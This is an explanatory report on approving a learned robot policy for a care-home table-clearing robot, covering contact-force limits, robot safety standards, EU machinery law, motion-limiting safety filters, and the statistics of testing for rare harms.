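$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_H} + \frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}.$$

Suppose the invented robot's arm has an effective mass of 4 kg. The specification models a hand as 0.6 kg with a stiffness of 75 N/mm, so the impact limit of 280 N allows a speed of up to 1.4 m/s. For the chest (40 kg, 25 N/mm), the same force limit allows 0.93 m/s, slightly below the arm's top speed of 1.0 m/s. If the approver applies the 65 N limit to an impact on the face (4.4 kg, 75 N/mm), the arm may move at only 0.16 m/s. So a speed that is acceptable near the resident's hands may be far too high when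 she leans over her plate and her face is within the arm's reach.

The pressure limits come from tests on 100 healthy adults and mark the point at which pressure starts to hurt. An 85-year-old care home resident with thin skin may bruise at lower pressures, so an approver should treat these values as upper limits and look for evidence about frail people.

ISO has since moved most of the specification into its main standard for industrial robot applications. The identical British edition, BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), includes the contact limits in Annex M. The annex is "informative", meaning guidance, but the standard also has separate clauses on limiting a robot's force and verifying biomechanical limits. Anyone working to the current standard should take the figures from Annex M instead of the 2016 document.

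### How often a safety function may fail

A limit on contact force only helps if the mechanism enforcing it works. ISO 13849-1, a general standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems, grades such mechanisms from performance level a, the lowest, to e, the highest. Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the mechanism unable to protect anyone, such as a relay that sticks and keeps the motors powered. The last column applies each range to the invented fleet.

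| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures across the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | 5 to 50 days |
| b | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 50 to 170 days |
| c | $10^{-6}$ to $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | 170 to 500 days |
| d | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 500 days to 14 years |
| e | below $10^{-7}$ | more than 14 years |

A dangerous failure can cause an injury only if someone needs the protection before the fault is repaired. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 made performance level d the usual requirement for an industrial robot's safety functions. The 2025 edition has a mandatory annex on how well each safety function must perform.

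The levels, including level d, were designed for safety functions, not for a whole VLA. A safety function has a defined trigger and a defined safe response, such as "when a hand comes within 0.33 m, stop the arm within 0.4 s". Engineers can say exactly what counts as a failure of that function and estimate how often it will fail from the failure rates of the sensors, relays and processors, the amount of duplication, and the share of faults that the system detects by itself. Clearing a table has no single trigger or safe response. Stopping may be right when a hand approaches but wrong when the robot is holding a cup of tea at an angle.

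A relay and a learned policy also fail in different ways. A relay wears out at a more or less random time, so a failure rate per hour describes it well. A policy may fail whenever it encounters a certain kind of scene, even when every component works. For example, it might reach past the resident's hand whenever a white mug stands on a white cloth. This would never happen in a home with blue mugs, but it might happen at every meal in another home. The failure rate then depends on the home as well as the policy. ISO 13849-1 addresses design errors in ordinary software with rules for specifying, writing and testing it, but these rules have no obvious counterpart for behaviour that a network learned from recordings.

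An approver can still set a maximum injury rate for the complete robot, including its policy. Meeting that limit would be the first of the four claims above, with its own evidence. Calling the limit a performance level would suggest an engineering analysis that nobody has done.

A learned safety function is a harder case. The person detector from the earlier example misses 1 approach in 1,000. If people approach the robot 15 times an hour, the detector misses an average of 0.015 approaches an hour, which is 15,000 times the upper limit for level d. The comparison is rough, since a missed person is not the same as a broken component, but it shows that a detector that sounds very accurate can fall far short of the reliability engineers expect of a safety function.

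### Which robot standards apply

ISO 10218-2:2025 gives contact limits, but it doesn't cover the table-clearing robot. ISO (2025) excludes service robots that the public can access, household products, human healthcare, and any use where non-working adults have access. It also omits the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. Its limits are still a useful reference, but meeting them would not show that the robot is safe in a care home.

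The standard offers little guidance on learned policies, even in factories. Its foreword lists four main changes since 2011, which concern robot applications, collaboration, functional safety and cybersecurity, but not machine learning. According to BSI, manufacturers can validate only an application as collaborative, not a robot on its own, and an application includes the workpieces and the task program. This suits a robot that repeats one job. A VLA that accepts any spoken request has no fixed task program, so its manufacturer would first have to decide which tasks the approval covers.

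The closer match is ISO 13482, which covers service robots in personal and commercial use. The current edition dates from 2014, long before VLAs. In June 2026, ISO listed its replacement as a final draft awaiting formal approval. The draft bases its requirements on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots. Until ISO publishes the new edition, an approver should check which version is in force before citing the standard.

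A robot that balances actively, such as a humanoid, may fall on someone when it loses power. ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover such robots in industrial workplaces. It was still a working draft in June 2025, and a year later ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, although several websites describe it as published. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), a preprint from August, found no published standard of this type for dynamically stable industrial robots. ISO 25785-1 will not apply in homes even when it is finished.

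The main guidance for the learned software itself is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions (ISO, 2024). A learned person detector that can stop the arm belongs in the first category, and a VLA with a separate backup stop belongs in the second. The report contains no mandatory requirements, as the certification company Nemko Digital notes, but it is a basis for a more detailed specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

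That specification was a committee draft in spring 2026. A blog post from the IET, a British engineering institution, describes its process of fault analysis, mitigation, testing, statistical assessment and monitoring. The draft treats gaps in the training data and changes in the environment as possible faults, and its statistical assessment requires representative data and stated confidence levels. This is much closer than the older standards to what someone approving a VLA needs, but manufacturers cannot certify against a draft.

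### What European law requires

In the European Union, the table-clearing robot would normally count as machinery. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Under the new regulation, the control system of a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not make it act beyond a defined task and movement space, and the machine must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. These rules resemble two of the four claims, those on limits to motion and on whether people can anticipate the robot. It is less clear how far the rules apply to a policy that stops learning before it is sold.

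The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery out of the direct high-risk regime of the EU's AI Act. Under the text from the Council of the EU (2026), the European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data, records, human oversight and robustness. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, concludes that manufacturers will not in principle need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

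Critics see a two-year gap. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, and that the technical standards manufacturers may use in the meantime cannot create protections missing from the law. This argument is strong for duties such as data governance but weaker for safety in general, because manufacturers must still assess and reduce the robot's risks, whether or not a neural network causes them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base this assessment on current technical standards until harmonised ones are available, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

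The new requirements may also be stricter for a learned safeguard, such as a person detector, than for the policy that makes it necessary. The amended AI Act defines a safety component as a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people. A VLA that moves an arm beside a resident seems to fit the second part. But to be high-risk under this route, the product must also need an assessment by an outside body. The Machinery Regulation requires one for self-evolving machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions, which could include the person detector.

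### Whether any of the rules requires modules

None of these standards or laws requires a manufacturer to divide the policy into perception, planning and control. TR 5469 allows for both AI inside a safety function and conventional safeguards around an AI system, and the BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance part of TS 22440 also covers both. The AI Act sets requirements for things such as documentation, accuracy and oversight, which a single network could in principle meet. The Commission could still add more specific requirements by 2028, although the Omnibus does not instruct it to require modules.

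In practice, the rules favour limiting the policy with a separate safety function. To claim level d, a manufacturer needs a function with a defined trigger, a defined response and a calculable failure rate. A stop circuit outside the VLA can meet that description even if no one understands how the VLA works. A manufacturer that relied on the VLA alone to avoid the resident's hand would have to show that the whole network did so reliably enough, and none of the published standards discussed here provides an accepted way to show that.

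## Limiting what the robot can do whatever the policy commands

Mechanisms that can limit a robot's motion, whatever its policy commands, range from a lighter arm to a neural network small enough for engineers to analyse mathematically. The more complex ones let the robot work faster and closer to people, but they depend on more information about the room, and that information can be wrong.

### Lighter arms and softer joints

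An arm with less moving mass does less harm in a collision, whatever command caused it. In the contact model from the previous section, the invented robot's 4 kg arm may strike a person's chest at up to 0.93 m/s. Cutting the arm's effective mass to 2 kg raises that limit to 1.28 m/s. The limit for a hand rises only from 1.4 to 1.5 m/s, because a hand is so light that either arm pushes it aside. Padding as soft as the tissue it touches halves the combined stiffness and raises the speed limit for every body part by 41%, from 0.16 to 0.23 m/s for the face.

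An arm's effective mass includes its motors. A gearbox with a ratio of 100 to 1 multiplies the inertia of the motor's rotor by 10,000 at the joint, so a slim arm can hit as hard as a heavy one. Some designers put a spring between the gearbox and the next section of the arm. In a collision the spring gives, so at first the person feels only the mass of that section. The spring also makes the arm overshoot and wobble, which matters more for fitting a cable into a hole than for lifting a mug.

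Software can make a stiff arm behave like a soft one. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), explains that commanding a position beyond a stiff surface produces large forces. Impedance control avoids this by making the arm act like a spring stretched between the gripper and its target. Suppose the policy wrongly commands a point 10 cm below the tabletop while the resident's hand is in the way. With a spring stiffness of 500 N/m, the gripper ends up pressing on the hand with 50 N. With 2,000 N/m, it presses with 200 N, well over the 140 N limit for a clamped hand.

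Many robots also stop when they measure an unexpected force, but this is too slow on its own. In the same contact model, the force on a clamped hand reaches 140 N once the gripper has moved 1.9 mm into it. The invented robot takes 0.1 s to react, so a stiff arm would have to move at less than 2 cm/s to stay within the 140 N limit.

A cap on how hard the motors can push works without delay. Lifting a 1 kg stack of plates takes about 10 N, so capping the gripper's force at 60 N would leave enough to lift the plates while keeping its steady push below even the 65 N limit for the face. An impact can still exceed the cap because a moving arm carries energy that the motors have already put into it, so the robot also needs a speed limit. Zhang and colleagues also describe "energy tanks", which give the controller a fixed amount of energy to use on its surroundings and block further pushing once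 that energy is used up.

None of these limits requires the robot to detect a person. If engineers build the caps on force and speed into the motor drives, the policy cannot exceed them.

### Keeping a distance

A faster or stronger robot can instead stay away from people. In speed-and-separation monitoring, sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot must have stopped before the two could touch. The required distance covers everything that can happen between the moment a person comes too close and the moment the robot is still:

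$$S = v_p(t_r + t_b) + v_r t_r + \tfrac{1}{2} v_r t_b + C + Z.$$

Here $v_p$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot, $t_r$ is the robot's reaction time, and $t_b$ is its braking time. The intrusion allowance $C$ is the distance a hand can reach into the monitored area before a sensor registers it, and $Z$ allows for errors in the measured positions.

If a carer walks towards the table at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves at its full 1.0 m/s, the carer covers 0.64 m in the 0.4 s the robot takes to react and stop. The gripper's stopping distance adds 0.25 m. The total is 0.89 m before either allowance is added, so the arm will probably have to stop whenever someone comes within about a metre.

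Slowing down reduces this distance. At 0.25 m/s, with equally hard braking, the robot stops in 0.175 s and needs 0.31 m. Even at very low speed it needs 0.16 m, because the carer keeps walking during the robot's reaction time.

A seated person is already within arm's reach. The previous section's trigger distance of 0.33 m is based on her hand moving at 0.2 m/s, but someone grabbing at a falling cup moves much faster. If engineers assume 1.6 m/s for her hand too, the robot must stay at least 0.16 m from it, however slowly the robot moves. It could then never take a mug from beside her fingers and, in practice, would stand still for most of the meal.

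The safety case for the resident therefore has to depend on force limits, while separation monitoring can protect people who walk past. The lowest speed limit, 0.16 m/s for an unpadded gripper near the face, is slow but workable, because the gripper would take about 6 s to cross a metre of table and the robot has four minutes for each task.

### Correcting commands with a barrier function

A safety filter can do more than switch between full speed and a stop. One common type uses a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that engineers calculate from the state $x$ of the robot and its surroundings. It is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the limit. For the table-clearing robot, $h$ could be the distance between the gripper and the resident's hand, minus a margin of 0.10 m. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*,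 give the condition that each command must meet:

$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

The remaining margin may shrink by at most a fraction $\gamma$ in each step, so if it starts at or above zero, it can never become negative.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.1, the filter runs 20 times a second and the gripper is 30 cm from the hand. The margin $h$ is 20 cm and may shrink by at most 2 cm in the next step, so the two may approach each other at up to 0.4 m/s. The limit falls to 0.1 m/s when only 5 cm of margin remains, so the arm slows down smoothly as it gets closer.

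At every step, the filter looks for the permitted command $u$ closest to the one the policy proposed:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(x_k).$$

If the policy commands 0.6 m/s towards the hand and 0.3 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the speed towards the hand to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. When the constraint is linear in the command, computing this correction is a small quadratic programme that a computer can solve in under a millisecond.

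The guarantee fails if no command satisfies the inequality. If the resident's hand moves towards the gripper at 0.5 m/s, the gripper has to back away at 0.1 m/s or more, and a wall or a joint limit may prevent that. Engineers therefore need a proof that a permitted command always exists. Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *X-Safe*, object that many barrier functions used on robot arms lack this proof. Zhang and colleagues add that contact can invalidate a barrier function, because different equations describe an arm's motion when it moves freely, presses on a surface or slides along it.

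A robot may have no filter on its commands even if the developer's description mentions a barrier function. Wang and colleagues trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, and used the function's inequality only to penalise unsafe commands during training. The penalty makes violations rarer, but nothing blocks them once the robot is in use. An approver could count such training as a reason to expect better test results, but not as a limit on motion.

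### Braking on the intended path

If the policy learned by imitation, a barrier filter that cuts the arm's approach speed but keeps its sideways motion pushes the arm off the path in the training demonstrations. The next camera image then shows the arm in a position that the demonstrations didn't include, where the policy is more likely to fail.

*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) describes path-consistent safety filtering (PACS), which changes the arm's speed but not its path. It works with diffusion policies, including VLAs that output action chunks. In about 5 milliseconds, a planner turns each chunk into the fastest smooth trajectory that passes through the chunk's points within the arm's limits. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter then checks a short piece of this trajectory followed by a complete stop.

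The check relies on reachability analysis. The filter calculates everywhere any part of the person's body could reach before the robot has stopped, given limits on her speed and acceleration and the sensors' delay and maximum error, so it doesn't need to predict what she will do. It does the same for the arm, using the arm's known path. If the two regions don't overlap, no collision is possible and the arm continues. If they do, the arm carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check. A verified stop is therefore always available, as long as the robot starts in a safe state.

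A hand that can move at 1.6 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 0.64 m of its starting point after 0.4 s, so beside a seated person this check would halt the robot as often as separation monitoring does. PACS can instead allow contact while the arm's kinetic energy is below a limit for the body part. Römer and colleagues used limits of 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 joules for a trapped hand and 0.001 joules for a fork near an eye. The invented robot's 4 kg arm has 2 joules at full speed, so it would have to slow to 0.36, 0.08 and 0.02 m/s to meet these limits. All three speeds are much lower than the 1.4 m/s that the earlier force model allowed for a free hand.

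The researchers tested PACS on a real arm that sorted blocks beside a person's hand, took blocks from a moving hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. They ran 30 trials for each combination of policy and task, and the average success rate was 79% without PACS and 80% with it. They recorded no violations with PACS, whereas every trial without it included a violation, and the arm was in a forbidden state 56% of the time. In the sorting task, the arm succeeded in 80% of trials with PACS and 43% with a barrier-function filter.

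A violation here means that the arm moved too fast for its distance from the person, not that it hit someone. Still, the result is a reason for caution when combining the failure rates of the policy and the filter. If a policy breaks the limit in every trial, the filter is the only protection, and the whole system fails as often as the filter does.

In simulation, PACS succeeded less often than the policy's usual controller, which has no safety checks, a gap that isn't visible in the average of 80%. On three standard tasks with a moving ball added, the usual controller succeeded in 91% of trials, while PACS succeeded in 69% when it allowed no contact and in 72% when it allowed low-energy contact. With its safety checks switched off, PACS succeeded in 70%, so braking itself had almost no effect on the success rate. Römer and colleagues attribute at least part of the gap to small errors in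 converting gripper positions into joint angles.

PACS never leaves the path, so if an obstacle does not move, the robot can only wait. If the resident rests her hand beside the mug and falls asleep, the robot may stand there until someone moves her hand or gives the robot another job. Römer and colleagues leave planning a way around such obstacles to future work.

### Avoiding objects that stay put

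The table and the teapot also need protection, and X-Safe is a filter for objects like these. It works with joint angles, so engineers can use it on a different arm without designing new safety rules. Before each action, it samples 1,024 nearby combinations of joint angles and uses a simulated copy of the scene to check which would cause a collision. It then cuts away the colliding regions with flat boundaries and samples again, up to 12 times, until a statistical test gives 99.5% confidence that collisions make up no more than 2% of what remains.

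If the proposed action might leave this region, X-Safe shortens it but keeps its direction. If the region fails the test after 12 rounds, the arm moves towards the region's centre, away from the obstacles. When Beaudin and colleagues replaced this retreat with a stop, the success rate in simulation fell from 66% to 44% because the arm got stuck near objects.

The table compares the filter with RAIL, an earlier filter that uses reachability analysis and a simplified model of the arm. The task, tested over 200 simulated episodes, was to move a can from one cluttered bin to another.

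| Simulated arm | Success | Time steps in collision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy without a filter | 73.3% | 31.3% |
| With RAIL | 53.2% | 0.8% |
| With X-Safe | 66.4% | 0.04% |

On a real arm, Beaudin and colleagues placed an obstacle in the policy's usual path. Without the X-Safe filter, the arm hit the obstacle in all 25 runs and finished 52% of them. With the filter, it hit nothing and finished 44%, but successful runs averaged 97 seconds instead of 54. In most of the failures, the policy kept pushing the arm towards the obstacle and the filter kept moving it back.

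In another test, a person tried to steer the arm into objects with a hand controller, and the filter kept it clear of them. This is close to the condition an approver cares about, because it replaces the policy's ordinary mistakes with deliberately bad commands. Beaudin and colleagues report the test as a demonstration and don't give the number of attempts.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. It allows collisions in up to 2% of the region around the arm, and it limits the chance of a collision only if the policy's actions are spread evenly over that region, which isn't true of a policy that keeps reaching for the same teapot. Beaudin and colleagues leave moving obstacles such as people, and hazards such as spilled liquid, to future work, so a robot that could protect the resident's crockery with X-Safe would still need another safeguard to protect her.

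### Verifying a small network in place of a large one

PACS and X-Safe check the policy's outputs without examining its internals. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) proposes changing the policy itself so that engineers can prove properties of it before the robot moves. Verification tools can prove that a network never gives a forbidden output for any input in a given range, but they work only on small networks. The proposed system, FEARL, therefore has a small network determine the final output.

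A large controller, which can be a VLA, condenses the images and the instruction into a context vector of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1, and sends it to a safety network. The safety network has just two layers of 32 units. It also receives direct sensor readings, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions, and it chooses the final action. In the indoor tests, it could make the wheeled robot turn left, turn right or go forward.

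Engineers then write rules about the sensor readings, for example that the robot must not go forward when something is close in front of it. For a range $R$ of readings $s$ and a set $U$ of forbidden actions, the safety network $\pi_S$ has to satisfy

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; \pi_S(s, z) \notin U \quad \text{for every context vector } z.$$

The rule covers every value that $z$ can take. The large model can affect the robot only through $z$, so the rule still applies whatever the model has misread in the image, and nobody has to know what the numbers in the vector mean.

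Training rarely produces a network that satisfies the rules for every input. Before deployment, a verification program divides the possible inputs into certified regions, where the rules hold, and the rest. In the simulated tasks, this took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes and certified 79% to 99% of the inputs. While the robot is running, the network's action goes straight to the robot if the current input lies in a certified region. Otherwise, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

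The results in the next table come from simulation. A violation means a collision or leaving the permitted area, and the last column gives the share of steps in which the shield replaced the policy's action.

| Simulated task | Success before and after shielding | Violations before and after | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 100% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor navigation, custom controller | 73.1% → 71.3% | 1.3% → 0% | 0.12% |
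| Indoor navigation, VLA controller | 80.1% → 68.2% | 2.7% → 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor navigation, four-legged robot | 89.6% → 87.2% | 1.6% → 0% | 0.74% |

Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small, which is true except with the VLA, the case that matters most here. The shield replaced only about 1 in 90 of the VLA's actions, but the success rate fell by 12 percentage points.

A real wheeled robot also ran a version of the indoor task for 18 episodes. It reached its goal in 61.1% of them with or without the shield. With the shield, collisions fell from 27.8% of episodes to none, although 18 episodes without a collision would not be surprising even if the true rate were 10%.

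The certificate itself has a small allowance for error. In the simulated tests, the program aimed for 99.99% confidence that no more than 0.5% of the certified volume breaks a rule. But a robot doesn't visit all inputs equally often. Corsi and colleagues prove a bound on the shielded policy's violation rate:

$$\text{violation rate} \le \rho \, d \, \mu.$$

Here $\rho$ is the 0.5%, $\mu$ is the certified share of the inputs, and $d$ is how heavily the robot concentrates on its most frequent inputs compared with visiting all of them evenly. With 79% certified and $d$ equal to 10, the bound is about 4%. A robot that works at the same few tables all day could have a much higher $d$, which would make the bound too loose to be of much use.

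These experiments are also a long way from an arm working beside a person. The tested robots chose among three or four actions, whereas a VLA for an arm sets several continuous values many times a second. The rules covered fixed boundaries and obstacles, not a person's moving hand. More sensor readings and finer control would also give the program a much larger space to certify.

### What the limits miss

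Any filter that depends on distance needs a reliable estimate of where people are. Römer and colleagues assume that the error in each measured position has a known maximum, but this assumption fails when the detector misses a person completely. The detector described earlier misses 1 approach in 1,000, which is 30 a day across the fleet of 500 robots. In those cases the filter would not protect the resident, even though the proof behind it is correct, but a padded arm with a force cap still would.

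Many household hazards have nothing to do with distance. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, point out that a hot glass can look almost the same as a cold one. If a carer moves a pan from the stove to the table, a filter that receives only shapes and positions cannot detect that the pan is hot, and it will let the robot push the pan against the resident's arm at a permitted speed. A thermal camera could solve this problem, but only if someone thought to install one beforehand. Tsai and colleagues also describe a lamp whose cord is caught round the handle of a glass pitcher. A robot that moves the lamp can pull the pitcher off the table without touching it.

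Stopping can be dangerous too. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 s, tilted the water by 22 degrees and spilled it. A gentler stop took 0.87 s and reduced the tilt to 5 degrees. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 0.22 m in the extra 0.14 s. A robot would therefore need a larger separation distance when carrying a full cup than an empty one, and the filter would need information about which cup the robot was carrying.

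A humanoid may fall when a filter freezes its joints, just as it may when it loses power. A fall from any cause can injure someone. In February 2026, a video circulated of a Unitree G1 losing its balance while performing for a crowd in China. Futurism reports that a man, apparently the robot's operator, tried to catch it. The robot thrashed its limbs as it hit the ground and bloodied his nose.

Eren Chen, who shared the video and says he works for another robot company, Booster Robotics, blamed the way the G1 learned to get up, saying its training leads it to do "whatever it takes to stand up after a fall". This is one person's reading of a video, not the result of an investigation, but it is plausible because Futurism notes that G1 robots often, though not always, thrash in other videos of falls.

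Developers have good reasons to train this behaviour. A humanoid can land in so many positions that engineers find it hard to design a get-up controller by hand, as He, Dong and colleagues explain in *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*. But if Chen is right, a simple limit might have prevented the injury. A robot that is already on the ground can't fall any further, so it can safely go limp and wait until nobody is near. A moment earlier, while it was still upright, going limp would have brought it down on the man who was trying to catch it. The safe response changed within about a second, and a filter for a humanoid has to track such changes. The table-clearing robot is much easier to approve because it has wheels and a stable base.

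### Whether a filter concedes the case for modules

One argument that modules are unavoidable is based on the inputs these filters need. X-Safe needs the position and size of every object, PACS needs people's positions with a known maximum error, and FEARL needs distances or the robot's own position. Each of these inputs brings back a module boundary, and much of the perception software that the developer removed to build an end-to-end policy returns in the safety system. FEARL also divides the policy itself.

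But the returning module only has to report where people and solid objects are, without having to recognise a crumpled napkin or locate a hole to within a millimetre, and it can err on the side of caution. The filter restricts only the policy's commands, so the policy still receives the full camera image and loses none of the detail that a fixed interface discarded in the 2015 grasping experiments. This is also why the proposed modular guardrails described earlier can contain an end-to-end policy.

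The table-clearing robot's low mass, padding, and caps on speed and force protect the seated resident from hard contact without any perception module. It needs a person detector only if its manufacturer wants it to move faster when nobody is close, or to stop for a carer who walks past. A humanoid that carries heavy loads can't rely on such limits alone, because a force cap low enough to be safe for a person's face would prevent it from carrying those loads.

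None of these limits would prevent the tea spill described earlier. Engineers have to test the policy itself to find out how often it causes accidents like that.

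## Testing the whole policy before it meets people

The most direct way to measure how often a policy causes accidents is to run the complete robot and count them. This works the same way for end-to-end and modular policies, because the test team doesn't need to know how the robot chose its motions. But serious accidents should be rare, and confirming that they are takes a great many tasks.

### The rule of three

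Suppose the policy causes a harmful event with probability $p$ in each task, independently of the other tasks. The probability of seeing no such event in $n$ tasks is $(1-p)^n$. After a clean record, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ that would have made that record less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

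When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$. The trials can be tasks or hours of operation. If a robot completes 300 tasks without a dangerous motion, we can rule out a rate above 1 in 100 with 95% confidence. One table-clearing robot does 300 tasks in five days, so testing is a quick way to catch a policy that is often dangerous.

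Counting injuries during use is a very slow way to approve a good policy. To show that the robot injures fewer than one person per million hours, the manufacturer needs about 3 million hours without an injury. A fleet working 2,000 hours a day would need 1,500 days, or just over four years, with the policy unchanged throughout. A single injury would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours. Residents would also be exposed to the robot before anyone had shown it was safe. Testing ten robots day and night beside dummies in a laboratory would avoid that exposure but take 34 years.

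A robot that only just meets the limit has a 5% chance of getting through 3 million hours without injuring anyone. Even a robot ten times safer than the limit has about a one in four chance of injuring someone in that time, so to have a good chance of passing, the manufacturer needs a policy much safer than the limit requires.

Software engineers faced this problem long before robots had learned policies. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed that if testers start with no knowledge of the failure rate, a long period without failure gives only even odds of another period as long. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, which may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing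 this with one machine would take about 340,000 years of testing without a failure. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that a developer would need 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

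Corsi and colleagues give the same reason for verifying a small safety network mathematically instead of relying on tests of the whole policy. They add that failures may still appear in situations the tests didn't cover. The rule of three assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of the tasks the robot will do. A thousand trials with blue mugs would not reveal the earlier fault with white mugs on a white cloth.

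### How to run a fair trial

Most published robot trials compare policies and don't estimate a rate of harm. An approver still needs to know how a good comparison works, because manufacturers will present results like these, and the same precautions apply when testers count accidents.

*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team, 2025) tested whether training a policy on many manipulation tasks helps it learn a particular task, compared with training on that task alone. A policy trained this broadly is called a large behaviour model, and the team trained theirs on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. They ran 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition.

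The team ran every policy from the same starting scene before moving on to the next scene. To reset the scene, the tester matched the live camera image to a picture of the intended layout. The policies ran in random order for each scene, so that a gradual change in the light would not favour one of them. The tester did not know which policy was running, since a tester who knew and hoped the new policy would win might wait a little longer before recording its failure.

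The broadly trained policies did better overall after further training on each task. In simulation, they clearly beat the single-task policies on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions, and on 10 of 16 when the team changed the conditions. But the team deliberately made the tasks hard enough that success rates would be around 50%, where differences are easiest to see. They warn that changing the difficulty can easily raise or lower the absolute rates. An approver therefore can't use a success rate from a study like this to predict how often a robot will succeed in a care home.

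Different staff rechecked about 27% of nearly 2,700 recorded runs and disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.3% of them. Disagreement at this rate hardly affects a comparison between success rates of 50% and 70%, but it would ruin an attempt to measure a danger that occurs once in 1,000 tasks, because the scoring mistakes would outnumber the events. Testers who count rare harms need instruments that record force and distance, and more than one person to review each doubtful recording.

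Fifty trials may also be too many or too few. With an ordinary statistical test, the team has to fix the number in advance. Adding 20 trials because the first 50 were inconclusive raises the risk of finding a difference that isn't real. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) presents a sequential test called STEP that avoids this problem. The testers choose a maximum number of trials, and a program works out beforehand which combinations of successes and failures would justify stopping at each point. It spreads the permitted risk of a false conclusion, usually 5%, over all the points at which they might stop. STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential tests. The table shows its results on real robots.

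| Comparison | Success rates | Trials of each before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel, after shorter or longer training | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23 |
| Cleaning up a spill, with an unfamiliar or familiar towel and mug | 28% and 80% | 8 to 13 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with clutter more or less often | 59% and 68% | undecided after 100 |
| Putting a carrot on a plate, with two different VLAs | 68% and 76% | undecided after 100 |

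The third row is the most worrying for an approver. More frequent clutter may have lowered the policy's success rate by nine percentage points, but 200 trials were not enough to tell. Snyder and colleagues calculate that if the observed rates were the true ones, the testers would need to allow for up to about 500 trials of each condition. A manufacturer who reports "no significant difference" after 50 trials in a new setting has therefore given very little evidence that the policy works as well there.

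Sequential testing can save a lot of time with a dangerous robot, because testers can stop as soon as it has caused too many harmful events. It cannot shorten the 3 million hours needed to test a safe one, because a robot at the limit would have more than a 5% chance of getting through a shorter test without a harmful event.

### More robots in more places

Even a well-run laboratory trial covers only a few rooms. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), in *RoboArena*, spread the evaluation over seven universities that had the same model of robot arm. Evaluators chose their own tasks and scenes, ran two policies one after the other without knowing which they were, and recorded which did better. They made 612 of these comparisons among seven policies. To check the ranking, they also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 runs. The ranking from paired comparisons was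 closer to the full results than one from a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks.

A larger successor, *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), reports 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices, food courts and factories. The researchers tested five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models on four kinds of robot. No system succeeded more than 13% of the time in any category of task. Across all systems, 30.7% of runs succeeded on the tasks that evaluators rated easiest, and 0.4% on those they rated hardest.

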